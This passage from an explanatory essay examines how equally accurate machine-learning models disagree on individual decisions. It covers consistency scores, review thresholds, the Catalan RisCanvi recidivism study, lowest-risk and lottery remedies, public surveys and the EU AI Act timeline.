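The two rules can give opposite results. If 5,200 of 10,000 models would refuse an applicant, a lender using the coin-toss test could refuse, because a lead that large would rarely arise by chance and another 10,000 models would very probably have the same majority. But the applicant's self-consistency is only about 0.5, so a lender using Cooper and colleagues' rule would abstain.

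Both rules, like averaging, cannot address the effect of a choice that all the models share, so an ensemble meant to flag preprocessing effects has to include models built with the alternative preprocessing.

### A score that uses probabilities

Counting votes ignores how close each model came to the opposite decision. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, use the predicted probabilities instead. For M models and S slightly altered copies v of a person's input x, their consistency score is

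c(x) = | (1/M) Σₖ fₖ(x) − ½ | − (1/(MS)) Σₖ Σⱼ | fₖ(x) − fₖ(vⱼ) |

The first part of the score is the distance between the average prediction and 50%, where the decision changes. The second part is the average amount by which a model's prediction moves when the input changes slightly. Suppose three models put Dana's chance of default at 54%, 62% and 70%. The average is 62%, which is 12 points from 50%. If small changes to her input move the predictions by 5 points on average, her score is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07. An applicant with an average of 90% and the same sensitivity scores 0.35. The system sends everyone who scores below a chosen threshold to a reviewer, so a threshold of 0.25 would send Dana but not the other applicant. A lender that refuses applicants at 10% would have to measure the distance from 10% instead.

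Banerjee and colleagues add a little random noise to the input's embedding. A prediction that stays the same under this noise may still change with a new table layout or a different imputed income, which can alter the input much more.

A system that chooses which predictions to review can make two kinds of mistake. It can send a correct prediction to a reviewer, which is called an audit cost, or let a wrong one through without review, which is called an audit risk. Raising the threshold sends more predictions to review, which reduces the audit risk but increases the audit cost.

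The experiments covered film reviews, pairs of sentences that might be paraphrases, and two tables of personal data written out as text. For each combination of task and language model, Banerjee and colleagues kept 100 fine-tuned versions that differed only in the random seed and had error rates within three percentage points of the best. They used the ensemble of all 100 as the reference and compared it with 500 random ensembles of each smaller size.

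On the paraphrase task, the full set of BERT models was wrong about 17% of the time. About 40% of a single model's wrong predictions went through without review, compared with about 25% for ensembles of three and about 15% for the full set. Most of the improvement came between three and ten models, so a lender may not need a very large ensemble.

Up to about 32% of cases could go to review. The researchers chose the highest threshold that kept this share no more than 15 points above the error rate. If the full set reached that limit, slightly more than half of the reviewed predictions would already have been correct.

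Banerjee and colleagues also prove that if the full set gives a case a high score, a small ensemble will probably do so too, provided the models' predictions are close together and change smoothly. The guarantee is weak for ensembles of practical size. One term in the probability of failure is 2exp(−Mε₁²/(8ε₂²)), where M is the number of models, ε₁ is the shortfall in the score that the developer tolerates, and ε₂ is the maximum distance of any model's prediction from the average. With ε₁ at 0.01, as in the experiments, and ε₂ at 0.05, reducing this term to 5% takes about 740 models. The support for using ensembles of ten therefore comes from the experiments.

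### Agreement on a wrong answer

Even the full set of 100 models missed some errors, because models can agree and all be wrong. Shared preprocessing can cause this. If every version of a heart-risk calculator counts patients with no recorded smoking status as non-smokers, the versions may all give an unrecorded smoker nearly the same score, far below the threshold. No rule based on disagreement would then send that patient to a reviewer. Many of the language models' answers that stayed the same under every table layout were also wrong.

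Checking for disagreement therefore does not replace checking predictions against outcomes. A lender could also review a random sample of the cases on which all versions agree.

### What a reviewer can add

Banerjee and colleagues assume that the reviewer always gives the right answer. That is reasonable for paraphrases, but no loan officer knows who will default. How much a reviewer helps depends on why the versions disagree. If Dana's income is missing, the officer can ask her what she earns. If one pipeline deleted "not" from a note, the officer can read the note. But if the versions disagree because one uses district A as the reference category and another uses district C, the officer has nothing to look up and must rely on judgement, so another officer might decide differently.

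Abstention can also turn into refusal. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, point out that proposals to abstain rarely include a plan for what happens next. Often nobody acts, which in effect refuses the applicant a loan. A lender that abstains needs a deadline for deciding these cases and enough reviewers to meet it.

Sending disputed cases to people could require many reviewers. In Cooper and colleagues' tests on the COMPAS data, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, so requiring a minimum of 0.75 would send at least half of the cases to a reviewer. Meyer and colleagues suggest using an ensemble to settle as many cases as possible and sending only the rest to reviewers. They say that if too many cases still remain, the developer should consider not using machine learning for the task.

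### How often models disagreed about Catalan prisoners

A study of a system in daily use found much less disagreement. Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. It is a logistic regression with 43 features. Of these, 20 are fixed, such as the age at which the person first became involved in crime, and 23 can change, such as education. Staff consider its rating of low, medium or high risk in assessments that inform decisions on parole and sentence conditions. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built possible replacements for RisCanvi and compared their predictions.

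Singh and Castillo first had to decide who counted as having reoffended, which is a preprocessing problem. People sometimes return to prison for a crime they committed before their first sentence, so a return does not prove a new offence. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a labelling algorithm and revised it until its labels matched those of researchers at the Catalan justice department. This gave them outcomes for 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's own training data.

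Their models are scoring systems that add up whole-number points. No feature can have negative points, which ensures that progress in rehabilitation never raises an inmate's score. The researchers searched from ten starting points for models whose error rates were within one percentage point of the best and differed little between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They ended up with 78 models.

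To judge how much these models disagreed, Singh and Castillo worked out the lowest agreement that was mathematically possible. Suppose r of K models are wrong about a person. With yes-or-no predictions, each of the r wrong models disagrees with each of the K − r right ones, so r(K − r) pairs disagree. For a given total number of errors, average disagreement is greatest when the errors fall as evenly as possible across people. This gives

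average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

Here μ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the fractional part of μ. In the table of five borrowers, three pipelines were each wrong about one borrower, so μ and δ are both 0.6. The limit is 1 − (1.44 − 0.24)/3 = 0.6, which equals the average self-consistency in the table, so the pipelines disagreed as much as their accuracy allowed.

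When many models each have an error rate e, the lowest possible average agreement between two of them is close to 1 − 2e(1 − e). For 78 models that each misclassify 35% of inmates, this is about 54%. Singh and Castillo found that two randomly chosen models agreed on 91% of the 1,881 people in the test set, all released in 2019. All 78 models gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of these people. Most of the disagreement was about people close to the decision threshold, although the points that the models assigned to each feature varied widely.

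This is good evidence that having many equally accurate models doesn't always mean severe disagreement. It comes from records of real prisoners and a task that the prisons perform. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have reduced disagreement, since rules about rehabilitation and group differences exclude many models that accuracy alone would allow.

Even so, about 30% of the test set, or more than 560 people, got a prediction that depended on which model was used. That number could grow with more models, and the researchers did not search for models that would reverse a particular inmate's prediction. High agreement also did not mean high accuracy. The models from which the search started averaged about 64.6% accuracy on the test set. If the 78 models were similarly accurate, the earlier equation for disagreement implies that two models that agreed 91% of the time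 were both wrong about roughly 31% of inmates.

Applying the result to preprocessing is an inference, because the 78 models have different coefficients but use the same 43 features, coded in the same way. Each feature has the value 0, 0.5 or 1. If a developer recoded an intermediate answer from 0.5 to 1 without retraining the models, every model that gives points for that feature would raise the inmate's score. All 78 might change their prediction from low risk to high and still agree. A test of preprocessing would have to compare models across different codings.

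### Giving each person the most favourable result

Singh and Castillo propose settling the disagreement by giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. An inmate is then predicted to reoffend only if every model predicts it. The table gives the test-set results in per cent. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders wrongly predicted to reoffend, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders wrongly predicted not to. An outside audit recommended CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, as the replacement.

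| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5 | 55.3 | 5.2 | 84.3 |
| CatBoost | 63.6 | 70.7 | 46.6 | 12.1 |
| Single scoring system | 64.6 | 70.0 | 43.0 | 17.0 |
| Lowest risk of 78 models | 71.2 | 70.6 | 27.8 | 31.1 |

RisCanvi's accuracy is high mainly because it predicts that almost nobody will reoffend. This is correct for most people, but it misses 84% of those who do reoffend. Compared with a single scoring system, the lowest-risk rule would wrongly flag about 200 fewer of the 1,881 people and miss about 77 more reoffenders. The rule also had the highest balanced accuracy of the remedies Singh and Castillo compared, which included combining the models and picking one at random for each inmate.

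Much of the gain in accuracy probably comes from the training data. Among people released between 2015 and 2018, the researchers could include only those who had already reoffended, because five years had not yet passed by 2019. Reoffenders therefore made up about 55% of the training data but only 29% of the test set, so the models tended to overestimate risk, and a rule that lowers everyone's score partly corrects this. On the training data, the rule was 72.3% accurate, compared with 76.0% for a single scoring system. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that the missing outcomes contribute to the rule's success, and note that any developer putting a system into use would also lack them. In a field where outcomes arrive quickly, the rule might reduce accuracy instead.

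The result also depends on how many models the developer includes. Adding a model can lower a person's lowest score but never raise it. Suppose 2% of the models a developer might build would rate an inmate as low risk. If the developer draws models independently, the chance of including at least one of these is 18% with ten models and 79% with 78. As Black and colleagues observed, for almost any prediction, there is an equally accurate model that would reverse it. With a large enough set, the rule would therefore rate almost everyone as low risk. An institution that uses this rule must fix the list of models in advance, as with averaging.

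Singh and Castillo defend the lowest-risk rule mainly on legal and moral grounds. They apply the principle of *favor rei*, which resolves doubt in favour of the accused, and point out that Spanish prison law calls for a judgement of probability. Inmates normally can't see the scoring rule and can't show that an equally good model would have rated them lower. The lowest-risk rule works like an appeal that succeeds automatically, and each score still comes from one model whose points staff can read. However, two inmates with similar records may get scores from different models. The rule also misses more reoffenders, and the public bears the resulting harm.

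The argument is strongest for punishments, where a mistake about a person's risk mainly harms that person. For loans, the equivalent rule is to lend if any defensible pipeline would approve the applicant. Under this rule, the lender in the table of five borrowers would approve Femi, Grace and Hugo, and Grace would default. A lender may accept that loss to avoid refusing people for arbitrary reasons, but it has no duty comparable to the presumption in favour of a prisoner.

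### Lotteries when places are limited

The favourable rule fails when there are too few places for everyone it would favour. In Bach and colleagues' study of German jobseekers, a random forest and gradient boosting each listed 8,971 cases for extra support. About 7,075 cases were on both lists and 3,792 were on only one. An agency with 8,971 places could not help everyone on either list. It could give places to the cases on both lists and draw lots for the remaining 1,896 places, which would give each case on only one list a 50% chance.

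Jain and colleagues argue that people can have a claim to a good because they need or deserve it, and that when there isn't enough for everyone with an equal claim, each should have an equal chance. Always choosing the people with the best predicted scores gives no chance to some whose claim is just as good. A lottery also helps when several institutions use the same model, because separate draws make it less likely that the same people lose everywhere.

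Using many equally good models does not achieve this by itself. Suppose ten people compete for five places, six of them qualify, and a model selects four who qualify and one who does not. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six who qualify and four ways to choose one of the other four, so 60 selections would have been equally successful. Jain and colleagues used hospital data on patients who might join a care programme to compare the selections that models produce with the much larger set of all equally successful selections. They ran 250 simulations of 1,000 patients for each combination of capacity and eligibility. They generated competing models in four ways, including using different subsets of features and shuffling the training data.

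Two selections by equally good models gave a patient the same result 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 69% to 80% for two selections drawn from all equally successful selections. In the setting with 250 places and about 320 qualifying patients, any single selection left out about 32% of qualifying patients, and 15% to 30% of qualifying patients were never selected by any model. Using hundreds of different models therefore gave a chance to only some of the people whom one model would have excluded.

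The comparison set cannot be fully identified when the decision is made, because nobody yet knows which selections will turn out to be equally successful. A lottery among all 1,000 patients would be a poor substitute, since only about 32% of those it selected would qualify, compared with about 88% under the models. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest weighting the lottery by predicted score, or randomising only among people near the cutoff.

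They report that the 10,000 selections with the best predicted scores differed in success by no more than about one percentage point on average. This supports a lottery near the cutoff, but the difference is small partly because exchanging one of 250 patients for another can change the success rate by at most 0.4 points, and the 10,000 best selections probably differ by only a few patients. The finding gives little indication of how much the success rate would fall if the lottery included people further from the cutoff.

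A lottery is needed only when places are limited. A lender with enough money can approve two borderline applicants instead of choosing between them. An official who can repeat the draw can keep going until a preferred person wins, so the institution should first fix who is eligible and each person's chance, then draw once and record the result.

### What people think of the remedies

Meyer and colleagues surveyed members of the public about these remedies. They analysed answers from 358 US adults, each of whom considered one of eight situations, such as detecting tumours, choosing people for tax audits or upgrading airline passengers. The researchers explained that two equally good models could disagree, then repeatedly asked each person which of two ways of resolving the disagreement they preferred.

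Participants chose a human expert in 79.5% of the comparisons that included one, and a random choice in 27.9% of those that included it. Training a more complex model was more popular than chance would predict, while using the original model was generally unpopular. People favoured human judgement more strongly when the stakes were high. Giving everyone in dispute the unfavourable result was the only option not significantly more popular than a random choice.

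The preference for a human expert is limited as evidence because the situations were hypothetical and participants may have imagined an expert who would find the right answer. Participants also usually preferred to avoid even small extra costs, such as $5 on a plane ticket, except in three situations, including tumour detection. The dislike of lotteries varied too. When participants proposed their own solutions before seeing any options, they often suggested a random choice for seat upgrades.

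The survey gives only limited support to Singh and Castillo's argument. Participants liked the favourable result more in decisions about rewards than in decisions about punishments, whereas Singh and Castillo consider the case for it strongest with punishments. However, none of the situations involved prison, and public preference does not determine what a prisoner is owed.

Learning that the versions disagreed did not significantly change how fair people thought the system was overall. They became slightly less confident that its decisions would be good, but slightly more willing to accept its use. So if people don't complain about the system, a developer can't conclude that they don't care how it handles disputed cases.

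### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications as high-risk, and Singh and Castillo note that the category also covers assessments of the risk of reoffending. Under the European Commission's *Article 10* text, developers must have suitable practices for managing their training, validation and test data, covering design choices, the assumptions behind the data, and preparation steps such as labelling, cleaning and aggregation.

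A lender would therefore have to account for how it prepared Dana's record, but these items do not limit how many decisions may depend on the preparation method. Singh and Castillo summarise another duty as showing appropriate accuracy, robustness and resilience to inconsistencies. They discuss conflicts between equally accurate models as part of this duty, but it is uncertain whether regulators will read it that broadly.

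As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to move the start date for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products under Annex I follow on 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The official technical standards, which would give developers a recognised way to comply, are mostly unfinished. The only one published by October 2026 covers quality management, so developers still have no official standard for testing whether a preprocessing choice changes individual results.
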